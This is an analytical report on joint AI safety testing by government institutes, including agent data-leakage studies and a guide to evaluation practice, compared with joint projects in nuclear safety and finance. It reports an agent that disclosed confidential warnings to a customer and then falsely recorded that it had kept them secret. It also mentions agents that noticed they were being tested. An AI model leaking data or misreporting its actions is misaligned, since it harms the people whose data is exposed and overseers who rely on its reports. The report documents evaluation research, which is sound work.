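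One of the settings was the token limit, which caps how much text an agent can use in one attempt. A token is a word or part of a word. When the teams doubled the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, Model E solved almost no additional tasks on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at the lower limit. It had mostly been repeating itself, and its reasoning became circular at some point in more than half of all its attempts.

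So how often a model runs out of tokens is a poor guide to whether it needs more. UK AISI recommends testing a comparable model at several token limits beforehand, then setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping. This point will probably be higher for more capable models. Model F was not tested on Cybench with the higher limit, so the Cybench evidence comes from one model.

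Repeating each task proved worthwhile. On Intercode, Model E solved 49 percent of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the figure for Model F was 57 percent. A single attempt at one of these tasks would have hidden this inconsistency. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so testers with little money could reasonably stop after five.

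Raising the temperature made one model less successful and barely affected the other. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E in their detailed results but as Model F in their summary, and UK AISI repeats the Model F label in its shorter account. The detailed charts clearly indicate Model E. Outsiders could not have settled the question by repeating the test, because the institutes did not disclose which models they used.

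The most worrying problems were faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed internet connections. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts.

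A better agent could have worked around many of these faults, so not every failure can be blamed on them. But they probably made the models look less capable than they were. In a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because people may take a low score to mean that the model is harmless. Seah and colleagues advise testers to check that every task can be solved and to consider leaving out tasks that repeatedly fail because of the environment.

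### Tests by pairs of institutes

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested models that companies had not yet released. They tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and then OpenAI's o1, which was released in December. Both tests covered abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development. The developers could still act on the results before release, whereas the Network tested Llama 3.1 after Meta had released it. Such tests depend on developers being willing to share unreleased models and on governments trusting each other with the findings.

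The Network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise. When its members met in Seoul in July 2026, UK AISI reported on written guidance and plans for more, particularly on agents. But pairs of institutes have continued to test together. The most useful of these tests for comparing methods is by Singapore and South Korea, which tried the same scenarios on two systems they had built separately.

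Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the first results. The Singaporean and Korean institutes gave three agents ordinary office jobs that involved sensitive data, such as welcoming a new employee. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each agent, for 660 runs in total. In Singapore, the best agent completed the job correctly and handled the data safely in 39 percent of its runs. In Korea, the same model did so in 8 percent. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in how the institutes set up the exercise and the software around the agents.

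The institutes refined the test and repeated it with 12 scenarios, six designed by each side, and a different set of three models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes agreed on the main features of the agents and the grading criteria but again built separate systems. The table shows the percentage of runs that were fully correct and fully safe. The same letter refers to different models in the January and June tests.

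| Test | Model | Singapore's runs (%) | Korea's runs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 39.4 | 8.2 | 31.2 |
| January | B | 13.6 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| January | C | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| June, Singapore's scenarios | A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| June, Singapore's scenarios | B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 23.3 |
| June, Singapore's scenarios | C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 3.4 |
| June, Korea's scenarios | A | 21.4 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
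| June, Korea's scenarios | B | 36.4 | 31.7 | 4.7 |
| June, Korea's scenarios | C | 19.2 | 18.3 | 0.9 |

The average gap fell from 14.7 points in January to 5.9 in June. Each June figure comes from about 60 runs, so gaps of less than about 15 points could easily be chance, and only one gap clearly needs an explanation. This is encouraging, but the models and many of the scenarios had changed, so the institutes' results may be closer for reasons other than better-aligned methods. Baek and colleagues emphasise the remaining variation and the difficulty of reproducing results on separate systems.

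The judge model did much better than those in the Network's agent exercise. In the samples that people checked, it agreed with them on 99.3 percent of the grading criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6 percent for Korea's. The most likely reason is that the institutes asked it narrow, factual questions. For example, they asked whether any email had disclosed an API key (a code that gives software access to a service) rather than anything "sensitive".

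However, part of the improvement comes from counting agreement on individual criteria rather than whole runs. A run has many criteria, and disagreement on one is enough to make the verdict on the whole run uncertain. Measured by whole runs, agreement in Singapore's sample was 91.7 percent, still well above the 72 to 77 percent in the Network's exercise, although the tasks and models differed.

The institutes also tried not to count an agent as safe just because it failed to do its task. If an agent never sent an email, they marked the question about what the email disclosed as "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. In January, 82 percent of the safety questions were not applicable for the weakest model in Korea's runs. Its score of 60 percent on the remaining questions is therefore almost no evidence of how it would handle private data if it could do the task.

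More capable agents, by contrast, could do the job but did not do it safely. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not disclose. In Singapore's June runs, two of the three models met every criterion for doing the job correctly, but neither had a fully safe run.

Testers also cannot rely on an agent's account of what it did. In a refund scenario, one agent noted that it must not tell the customer about the warnings in their file. It then sent the customer the warnings and recorded that it had kept them secret.

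## Have the joint tests produced shared safety practice?

The joint tests led to a written guide and some common habits within the tests themselves. It is much less clear that any institute now works differently when it tests a model alone. The guide also relies heavily on guidance that the United States published separately, so it may owe less to the tests than the order of events suggests.

### From the exercises to a guide

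The institutes ran the exercises mainly to improve their methods. The UK AI Security Institute says all three aimed to refine best practices for testing advanced AI. The last exercise was in July 2025, and the members took another year to publish a guide.

In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, for workshops with researchers and companies. CAISI, the American institute, hosted the meeting, where the members also confirmed the Network's new name.

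When the members adopted the new name, they also changed their focus and committed themselves to the science of measurement. The UK government justified this largely by arguing that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. Better measurement can also help to find dangerous capabilities, so the change did not rule out work on safety. But a company choosing a chatbot needs different tests from a government checking whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The members mention both uses in the guide but put more weight on adoption.

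On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus. Some were very general, but others described steps evaluators could take. According to UK AISI, members agreed that evaluators should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and should decide in advance whether to measure a model's best performance or how it performs in ordinary use. They also agreed that evaluators should check transcripts for errors even when money is short, and should consider different languages and cultures. The members also listed five open questions.

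The guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It is more specific than the consensus, for example on how to improve prompts. Evaluators often try several prompts to find out what a model can really do. If they test them on the questions used for the final score, they may end up with a prompt that suits those questions and little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for first experiments, 150 for improving the prompts and 46 for the reported score. Nobody should look at the last set until the prompts are final.

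### Which lessons reached the guide

Several recommendations match problems that testers had met in the exercises.

| What the testers found | What the guide recommends | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Length limits and answer extraction lowered a maths score | Look for formatting errors, and compare early results with published scores | Indirect |
| Different prompts gave different reading scores | Always score answers in the same way, but let the purpose decide whether prompts must be identical | Close |
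| A single attempt hid how inconsistent an agent was | Run several trials of each question | Close |
| A higher token limit barely helped one agent | Report how much reasoning the model was allowed | Weak |
| Judge models were often too lenient | Check judges against human grades on a representative sample | Close |
| Faulty test environments caused failures | Start with small runs, and read the transcripts of failed ones | Close |
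| Some agents treated a task as a simulation | Report signs that a model knows it is being tested | Close |
| Safeguards varied between languages | Nothing specific | None |

The maths exercise is the best-known success of the joint tests, but the guide contains no explicit rule on answer-length limits or on how software should extract an answer. An evaluator who followed the guide would probably still have caught Singapore's error, because the Network advises evaluators to compare their first results with the developer's own scores and investigate large differences. It gives this advice because the company hosting a model may run it in a weakened form, not because of errors like Singapore's.

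The advice on logs is closer to what the three institutes did in 2024, when they found the cause of the gap by exchanging code and output logs. The Network recommends keeping every input and output, the judge model's grades, the model and code versions, and all the settings. Without these records, two institutes might never find out why their scores differ.

The guide recommends that evaluators measure how much judge models disagree with people, but it does not say how much disagreement is acceptable. A judge that disagreed with people on a quarter of tasks, as those in the agent exercise did, could still satisfy the recommendation. The institutes had also discussed registering their methods before a test. The guide describes this as best practice, but only in its glossary.

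The lack of advice on languages is the most surprising gap, because a group of ten members can supply native speakers more easily than any one institute can. The advice may be missing partly because the language exercise tested safeguards, which the guide does not cover. But the American institute had found in 2024 that a model's general knowledge also varied greatly between languages, and tests of knowledge are well within the guide's scope.

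Even a close match does not show that an exercise led to a recommendation, because repeating measurements and keeping records are ordinary good practice in science. None of the 27 entries in the guide's bibliography is a report on the three joint exercises, though one is a paper on log analysis that the British and American institutes wrote together.

### How much came from the American draft?

The Network says its guide builds "most notably" on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark tests. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network announced its consensus. The guide refers to the draft ten times in its main text, often for more detail.

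The two documents also have much the same structure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the American practices by number. The practices begin with setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, and continue with designing the test, tracking results and debugging. The Network's guide covers these subjects in the same order. It also uses three of the draft's design principles: comparability, resemblance to real use and cost control. The guide includes a fourth, which NIST calls performance optimisation, as "capability elicitation".

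This is good evidence that the guide would have looked broadly similar if the joint tests had never happened. The guide does draw on other members' work. Its division of questions into three sets comes from a British protocol, and some of its advice on judge models refers readers to a Singaporean handbook. The joint work could also have influenced the American draft, since the American institute had helped lead the maths exercise and had hosted the San Diego meeting before it released the draft. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* credits CAISI's work with American AI organisations and measurement research "at NIST and beyond", and does not mention the joint tests. The American influence on the guide is therefore much better documented than any influence from the tests.

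A practice can be shared even if it originated in the United States. If a French or Kenyan evaluator adopted a NIST method because the Network had endorsed it, the Network would have helped to spread it. But the Network's effect is hard to show, because NIST had already published its draft for anyone to use and was addressing the same outside evaluators. Someone would have to find evaluators who adopted the method because ten governments recommended it and who would have ignored it as an American document.

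### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers automated tests in which a model answers existing questions and software or another model grades the answers. The Network excludes several other kinds of evaluation:

- **Tests of agents**, which carry out tasks with tools.
- **Red-team tests**, in which people try to break a model's safeguards.
- **Propensity tests**, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving a user.
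- **Human uplift studies**, which measure how much a model helps a person do something compared with, for example, an internet search.
- **Expert assessments** of whether a model can do specialised professional work.
- **Open-world evaluations**, an emerging field.

It also excludes the design of new tests and the interpretation of results.

The joint exercises on safeguards and agents therefore fall largely outside the guide's scope. Only the 2024 exercise fits it well, and the members had thought its questions too easy to reveal much.

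There are reasonable grounds for starting with automated tests. The Network expects new evaluators to begin with them, and says that many of its recommendations also apply to agents. Methods for testing agents are still changing quickly, so detailed rules might soon be out of date. UK AISI says the members plan to turn to agents next.

Still, the scope suggests that agreement is easiest on tests that have the least to do with danger. A benchmark can show that a model knows a lot of chemistry, but an uplift study is needed to show whether a novice could do something harmful with that knowledge, and a propensity test to show whether the model would act harmfully without being asked. Downs and colleagues would predict roughly this pattern of agreement, since a rule on keeping logs requires very little of a government.

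The most important omission may be how to interpret scores, because a score affects safety only when somebody decides what it means. Two governments can agree that a model solves 60 percent of a set of cyber tasks and still disagree about whether it is safe to release. The members' open questions included whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the property they measure could lead to real harm.

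The United States has gone further on its own with NIST's draft, which also covers AI agents and ends with a part on analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty and to avoid claims broader than the test supports. The Network's guide has no equivalent part, though it does tell evaluators to report standard errors or similar measures in a list of common problems with debugging.

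By July, individual institutes had written about three of the five open questions. Singapore discussed how to test whole AI systems as well as models. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as questions on chemical or biological weapons. France advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision that their results will inform. UK AISI's summary lists no such paper on the other two questions, which concern risk models and how flexible report templates should be. The papers may help members agree later, but for now each gives the view of one institute.

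### The American role

The United States helped lead the first exercise in 2024 but is not among the nine participants listed in the reports on the language and agent exercises. It did not leave the Network altogether. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found a record of American input on the cyber part of the February 2025 exercise, which ran alongside the language tests. They rate the evidence for this input as low, and they found no American role in the agent exercise five months later.

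One member institute wrote down its own method and invited the others to a meeting, and much of that method reappeared in the joint guide. It largely stayed out of the later tests but had more visible influence on the guide than most of the institutes that took part. This is awkward for functionalists, who expect shared habits to grow out of shared work.

American officials have been open about wanting this influence. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" as one of CAISI's focus areas. A government with that aim has a reason to help write guidance even if it sees little benefit in grading chatbot answers in nine languages. The guidance can still be good, and other governments also promote methods that their own institutes developed. But the US may withdraw its support if the common method stops resembling the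 American one.

### Did all members share in the work?

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test is different from controlling it. They distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and access to models that a test needs. They also ask on what terms an evaluator gets these resources, whether the test is good enough for its purpose, and whether the evaluator could publish the results and repeat the work without anyone's permission.

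Adan and colleagues applied these questions to 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled only the design of a test had partial independence at most. For example, the African research community Masakhane designed a benchmark called Uhura but ran it through the online services of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly on free credits. Those companies could have withdrawn access. Sunbird AI in Uganda had much more freedom because it designed its own study of speech recognition and ran it on processors paid for by a grant. The finding is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

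They then recorded what each institute did in the Network's three exercises. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so most members could have a recorded role in at most two. The table sets what each institute did against the number of exercises in which it has a recorded role.

| Institute | Ran models | Led the exercise or a part of it | Led or added to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
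| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | None | 1 of 2 |
| European Union | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Adan and colleagues class Kenya's part in the language and agent exercises as "extractive collaboration", meaning that Kenya supplied work for tests that others controlled. In the language exercise, Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. Members discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore ran the models and built the grading guide and the tool for calculating results. Kenya had no documented say over which models to test or how to measure them.

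The published record supports this description of who did what, but the label is too harsh in some respects. Vij and colleagues report that the datasets and metrics from the language exercise are publicly available on Moonshot, Singapore's free testing platform. Anyone can download the two models. Kenya could therefore repeat the test without Singapore's permission if it had enough computing power. That may be a real obstacle, because Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan institute has its own dedicated computers.

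Kenya's role also grew. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools that the agents needed. That was about one in eight of the fraud tasks, and the rest came from public datasets. Adan and colleagues therefore raise their rating of Kenya's independence from "none" to "minimal". They keep the exercise in the same class because Singapore still ran the tasks and set the rules for scoring them. But Kenya contributed much more than data, while the same class also includes a Spanish study for which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans without any documented part in its design.

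Canada's role weakens the idea that the division simply follows wealth. Canada translated, graded and analysed answers in both exercises, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. Adan and colleagues also point this out, and add that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise. They could not settle the question from the published documents they used, and they plan to interview participants.

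They also note that judge models in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring, so the people most likely to notice such errors could do little to correct them. More control would probably help, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable judge. Japan was one of the leaders of the language exercise, and the judge model still did worst in Japanese.

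Two members have no record of running a model, which is the most important finding for shared practice. Many of the hardest problems in the exercises came from setting up the test: choosing limits, extracting answers and finding broken files. An institute that only translates and grades gets good practice at judging answers but little at solving these problems. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant receive direct access to models and computing power and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. Results might then be harder to compare, because each part would have its own rules. Singapore and South Korea reduced this problem in their later tests by agreeing on the grading criteria and building separate systems.

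### Use outside the joint tests

By late 2026 the members had clearly reached the first of the four degrees of shared practice, agreement in words, and for some methods the second, use in a joint exercise. For instance, Singapore tested token limits and other settings to find suitable ones before the language exercise, months after a tight length limit had helped to spoil its maths score. It may have learned to do this from the maths exercise, or it may have planned to do it anyway.

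The use of repeated runs is a better sign that lessons lasted. The language exercise relied mainly on single runs, and Vij and colleagues concluded afterwards that several runs would make results easier to reproduce. Singapore and South Korea repeated every scenario in their 2026 tests. But these were also joint tests, so they don't show what either institute does alone.

There is little evidence of the third degree, use in an institute's own work, and no clear case of an institute changing its own testing because of the exercises or the guide. The British institute very probably follows some of the recommendations, but it wrote them before the Network adopted them. The guide is addressed to outside evaluators, and no member promises in it to follow the advice itself. By early December 2026 the guide had been available for less than five months, so its effects may not be visible yet.

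Singapore would be a good place to look for margins of error, because its 2024 maths score had none, unlike the American and British scores. If, among its reports on tests it ran alone, only the more recent ones include margins, that would be evidence that its practice had changed, but not of why. Looking at Kenya and Canada would show whether an institute can adopt a method without having run the models in a joint test.

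There is even less evidence for the fourth degree, a change in what developers do. Vij and colleagues suggest possible lessons for developers, but they call the systems Model A and Model B in their results, so readers cannot tell which scores belong to Mistral's model and which to Google's. Seah and colleagues do not name the agents they tested. If a later version of one of these models resisted jailbreaks better in Kiswahili, outsiders could not link the improvement to the exercise.

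The nine governments may have found it easier to publish because none had to criticise a company by name. The British and American tests of unreleased models reached developers more directly, but outsiders could judge their effect only if the institutes published what they told the developer and what it then changed, which would probably require the developer's consent.

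## What have joint projects done for safety in nuclear power and finance?

The joint AI tests are too recent to show whether working together creates lasting habits. In nuclear power, governments have run joint projects on reactor safety since 1958, so regulators have had decades to use the results. In finance, regulators have tried to test new products across borders and central banks have built a payments platform together, but neither effort has shown as much benefit for safety as the nuclear projects.

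### How countries share an experiment

Engineers can't stage a full reactor accident, so they simulate accidents with computer programs, called codes, and check the codes against experiments in smaller test plants. One such plant, PKL in Germany, reproduces the cooling system of a large reactor at full height but with 1/145 of its volume. These plants cost so much that few countries can keep one running alone.

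The Nuclear Energy Agency, a semi-autonomous body within the OECD, helps countries share the costs and results of reactor safety experiments. Its *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012) describes the usual procedure. The operator of a test plant offers a programme of experiments, and its government takes the proposal to the agency's committee on reactor safety, where experts from other countries comment on it. Governments that want the data then sign up for a limited period and a limited sum. The host typically pays half of the cost and the other members split the rest. In a €10 million programme with eleven members besides the host, each of the eleven would pay about €450,000 on average and receive all the data.

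Members can also change the programme. Some projects leave one or two tests undecided until late in the project, so members can choose them after seeing the first results.

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*, organisations in the agency's member countries that don't help pay for a project can usually get its results three years after it ends. This delay gives countries a reason to join.

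The agency's members have completed nearly 60 projects in this way, but each one needs a willing host. Around 2000, a group of experts listed important test plants that were in danger of closing. The agency organised joint programmes at two, PKL and the Swiss plant PANDA. A third, SPES, got no programme because its own country did not support it, and foreign subscriptions could only supplement national funding.

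### The end of the Halden reactor

The oldest of these projects has the same weakness on a larger scale. In June 1958 the agency and a Norwegian research institute, now called IFE, agreed that countries would jointly run an experimental reactor in Halden. Researchers measured how nuclear fuel behaved in the reactor, both in normal use and in simulated accidents. Among other things, they studied how fuel can break up, move inside its metal tube and escape when a reactor loses its cooling water.

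Members renewed the Halden programme every three years, and Norway covered about 35 percent of the cost, according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project*. The project lasted 60 years, even though members could have left at any of some twenty renewals. Its broad range of supporters probably helped. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project* reports that around 80 organisations in 17 countries, including regulators, companies and research bodies, support the work on fuel and materials.

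IFE closed the reactor for good in June 2018. World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned* reported that IFE had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in seven years and had needed emergency money from the Norwegian government. Many countries considered the reactor a strategic asset, and the project's members paid for research that depended on it. But IFE, a Norwegian foundation, bore the financial risk of running it alone.

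The fuel project continued without its reactor. Researchers examined fuel they had already irradiated and ran further tests in shielded laboratories at Studsvik in Sweden, though problems transporting the material delayed them. The project is due to end in December 2026. Its data will remain available after that, because IFE spent several years compiling the old results into a database that the agency's member countries can now use.

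The successor framework, FIDES-II, spreads its experiments over several countries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *FIDES II Agreement* commits its members to share goals, resources and results across different test facilities, and the current programme runs to 2027. Closing one reactor would no longer end the whole programme, though it would still end any experiment that only that reactor can do.

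Such experiments can take decades. A project to find out how heavily used fuel reacts to a sudden surge of power began at the French reactor CABRI in 2000 and was still running in 2026. The agency expected the results to help several countries revise their safety limits. The reactor first needed a new water loop, and technical problems and safety upgrades then caused long delays.

### Predicting a result before seeing it

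The agency also runs exercises called International Standard Problems. Teams from different countries receive a careful description of an experiment, calculate what should happen, and compare their answers with one another and with the measured result. In some exercises, the teams do their calculations before seeing the measurements. Karwat (2000) catalogued the first 43 exercises, and the agency had held 50 by 2012.

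For the 45th problem, experimenters in Karlsruhe overheated a bundle of simulated fuel rods and then flooded it with water. The teams knew the starting conditions and had to calculate, among other things, the highest temperature in the bundle. A team whose answer was far off could look for the mistake in its code or in how it had used it.

The second kind of mistake turned out to matter a lot. Two teams can run the same code on the same experiment and get different answers, because each has to decide how to represent the plant in the computer. Nuclear engineers call this the user effect. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had the same problem in 2024, when their settings changed a model's maths score.

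Teams' predictions can differ enough to change a judgement about safety. In a similar exercise, teams calculated whether heavily used fuel would survive a sudden burst of power. They broadly agreed that the short bursts planned in a Japanese reactor would break the metal tube around the fuel, but they were split on whether the tests planned in an American reactor would break it. In another comparison, on fuel pellets that press against the tube from inside, much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about how many cracks each pellet had and how much friction there was between pellet and tube. The organisers then extended the exercise to address this disagreement.

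The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's experts then agreed which experiments a code should be able to reproduce. For each type of accident, they listed the physical processes that matter and chose the best tests of each process from plants around the world. The agency calls agreeing on these lists a major achievement. The lists are the closest thing in this section to a shared safety practice, because an engineer in any member country can check a code against the same evidence. They don't oblige regulators to set the same limits, and the agency doesn't report how many regulators require the lists to be used.

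### Did regulators use the results?

The clearest case is LOFT, an American test plant with a real nuclear core and about one-fiftieth the volume of a power reactor. Ten countries joined a project there in 1983. In two of the experiments, the operators simulated the complete break of a main cooling pipe under conditions chosen to match licensing cases in the United States and the United Kingdom. The agency credits the project with helping its members settle their national safety cases, though its summary does not name the decisions.

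Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had Soviet-designed reactors with an unusual system for condensing steam, which is supposed to keep the pressure down after a pipe breaks. Their safety authorities still had questions about whether it would work, and asked for the evidence themselves. The European Commission paid for three experiments at a Russian test centre near Moscow, and in 2001 the agency set up a joint project to agree on how to interpret the results. Its members concluded that the accidents tested would not seriously challenge the system.

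A third project studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which about 20 tonnes of molten material collapsed into the bottom of the reactor vessel, but the vessel held. Between 1988 and 1993, researchers examined pieces of the vessel's steel to work out how hot it had become and how close it had come to failing. They found that a vessel could fail if it was very hot and under high pressure, and the agency reports that this supported plans for managing severe accidents.

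Some regulators could act without a joint project. Reactor operators add boron to cooling water because it absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction, and engineers worried that a slug of water without boron might reach the core after a small leak. Experiments at PKL showed that the boron concentration would stay above a certain level even in bad conditions, and the agency then considered that the question needed no further experiments. The United States had dealt with the risk through emergency procedures instead.

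Most of this evidence comes from one review by Ashok Thadani, a former research director at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Victor Teschendorff, who supervised safety research at Germany's technical safety organisation. Both had also chaired groups within the agency. They know how regulators use experiments, but they had reason to present the projects well. Even so, their conclusions are fairly modest. They write that experiments seldom settle a safety issue and that projects take too long to help with urgent ones. A licence or safety limit that cites the projects' data would be stronger evidence than the review.

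Regulators also take part directly, and those that help choose the experiments don't have to be persuaded afterwards that they were relevant. Halden's research on control rooms and human error became a separate project in 2021. The agreement for its current phase (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2024) names the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US Department of Energy and an industry research institute.

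### Securing nuclear material in Russia

American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on a more urgent danger, the theft of nuclear material. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia inherited about 603 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that would have been attractive to thieves. The Soviet security system, which had relied heavily on watching people and punishing them severely, was breaking down, and nuclear workers were being paid late.

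In February 1992 the directors of two Russian weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts, who returned the visit the same month, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *Moment Caught on Film Becomes Historic Photo*. The two governments signed an agreement on securing nuclear material in 1993, but it made very little progress. The laboratories then took over, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. Charles Curtis, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, gave the American laboratories start-up money in April 1994, and they signed their first contracts with Russian institutes in June. They could hire Russian scientists directly and pay them from research or discretionary funds, according to PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*.

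A Russian laboratory built a model security system and showed it to other nuclear sites in spring 1995. The Russian minister for atomic energy was so impressed that he had the display moved to his ministry in Moscow. The project is a very good example for functionalists, since specialists succeeded where a government agreement had stalled. However, the specialists still needed an American official to pay for the work and a Russian minister to let it spread.

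Many of the security measures were simple. Workers bricked up windows, strengthened doors and put seals on containers. Sites required two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. More complete systems had cameras, motion detectors and computerised inventories. At Mayak, a major producer of plutonium, workers laid interlocking one-tonne concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers. By February 2001 the blocks protected over 15 tonnes of plutonium, enough for more than 1,800 bombs.

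GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, gives the state of the whole programme at that date:

| Security system | Buildings | Material protected (tonnes) | Share of the 603 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81 | 86 | 14% |
| Basic measures only | 34 | 106 | 18% |
| Both | 115 | 192 | 32% |

The auditors visited nine sites and judged that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft. They also found a gate to a building with nuclear material open and unguarded. The Department of Energy had no way to check whether the systems kept working after installation. It was not installing anything in another 104 buildings because Russia restricted access to them.

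Upkeep remained the main worry. In 2001 the department expected to spend $823 million on finishing the installations and $712 million on helping Russia run them until 2020. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* from 2007 still called the long-term future of the upgrades uncertain. The last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, were more encouraging. American teams rated 25 sites on seven measures of their ability to maintain their systems, including training and repairs. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), the number of high ratings had risen by about half since its 2010 review and the number of low ones had fallen by about half. The teams had helped to improve the sites they rated, but they also recorded many remaining concerns, including slow guard forces and a lack of money.

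In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all the cooperation. It had already announced in 2013 that it considered the work at its own sites essentially complete. Some projects were left unfinished, including several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors at one site, and the American team could not find out whether anyone completed the work there. The US Congress then largely prohibited new spending on such work in Russia.

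A small part of the cooperation continued, with American specialists giving Russia's civilian nuclear regulator technical support on 11 regulations, for example on assessing how vulnerable a site is to theft. This work may have lasted because both sides could treat it as an exchange between equals and because it needed no access to secret sites. It is mostly unknown whether the sites follow the regulations. Experts who spoke to GAO were more confident about protection against outsiders than about protection against theft by employees, which Russian managers had always given less attention.

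*Epilogue* (Hecker, 2023) gives the most favourable verdict. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos when the work began, writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true and that Russia lost only minimal amounts of nuclear material. It is unclear how much the programme contributed to this remarkable outcome, because Russia's economy also recovered and its security services tightened their control over the closed cities that hold most of the material.

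The programme almost certainly reduced the risk of theft while it ran, because stronger doors and working inventories make theft harder whatever the political situation. It is a poor example of trust spreading from one area to another, because after twenty years of close work between the laboratories, their governments could not keep even the original project going. Yuri Churikov, a Russian participant, wrote that the experience showed what was possible "in the presence of normal state-to-state relations".

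### Financial trials that rarely reached a test

Financial regulators have tried to learn together about new products. Many run a "sandbox", in which a firm can try out a product under supervision. In January 2019 the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of regulators, began a trial that would let firms test products in several countries at once. Regulators could learn from a joint test how to protect customers before a product spread across borders.

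Neither of the first two rounds got far:

| | First round, 2019 | Second round, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms admitted to planning | 8 | 9 |
| Tests completed | 0 | 2 |

GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) reports several problems with the first round. The regulators did not define "cross-border testing" because they assumed everyone would know what it meant. Some firms wanted to test a product, while others only wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator. Firms had to apply to each regulator separately, and some sent as many as 14 applications. None of the eight chosen firms produced a plan that satisfied every regulator involved. Several could not find the partner they needed in a foreign market, usually a bank or another licensed company.

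For the second round, the regulators wrote a definition, created a single application form and gave each firm one lead regulator. This made applying easier, but firms still had to meet each regulator's own criteria, which was the main obstacle. For example, only some regulators accepted unlicensed firms. The regulators had said from the start that they would not harmonise their rules. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) explains that the firms that dropped out at the planning stage either withdrew or could not get the regulators to agree to their plans. It counts six such firms, although a fall from nine firms to two means that seven dropped out.

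The two tests that went ahead were unusual. In one, Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, tested software that looks for signs of trouble in companies' public filings. All four regulators involved were Canadian, so the test crossed only provincial borders. In the other, BR-AG, a Polish company, worked with regulators from Lithuania, the Gulf, Kazakhstan and Bermuda on a template for reporting environmental risks. Both products were tools that regulators themselves could use. Many countries don't require a licence for such tools, so the tests avoided the hardest legal questions.

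The regulators liked Bedrock's software, which did in seconds what would take an expert several hours. But GFIN's review gives no figures for how often the software raised false alarms or missed a real problem. Participants said they should have agreed more clearly on what counted as success. Bedrock later worked with the Australian regulator on a related tool, so the trial may have led to some practical use. The trial did little to show how several countries could test a risky financial product on real customers.

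### The payments project that the BIS left

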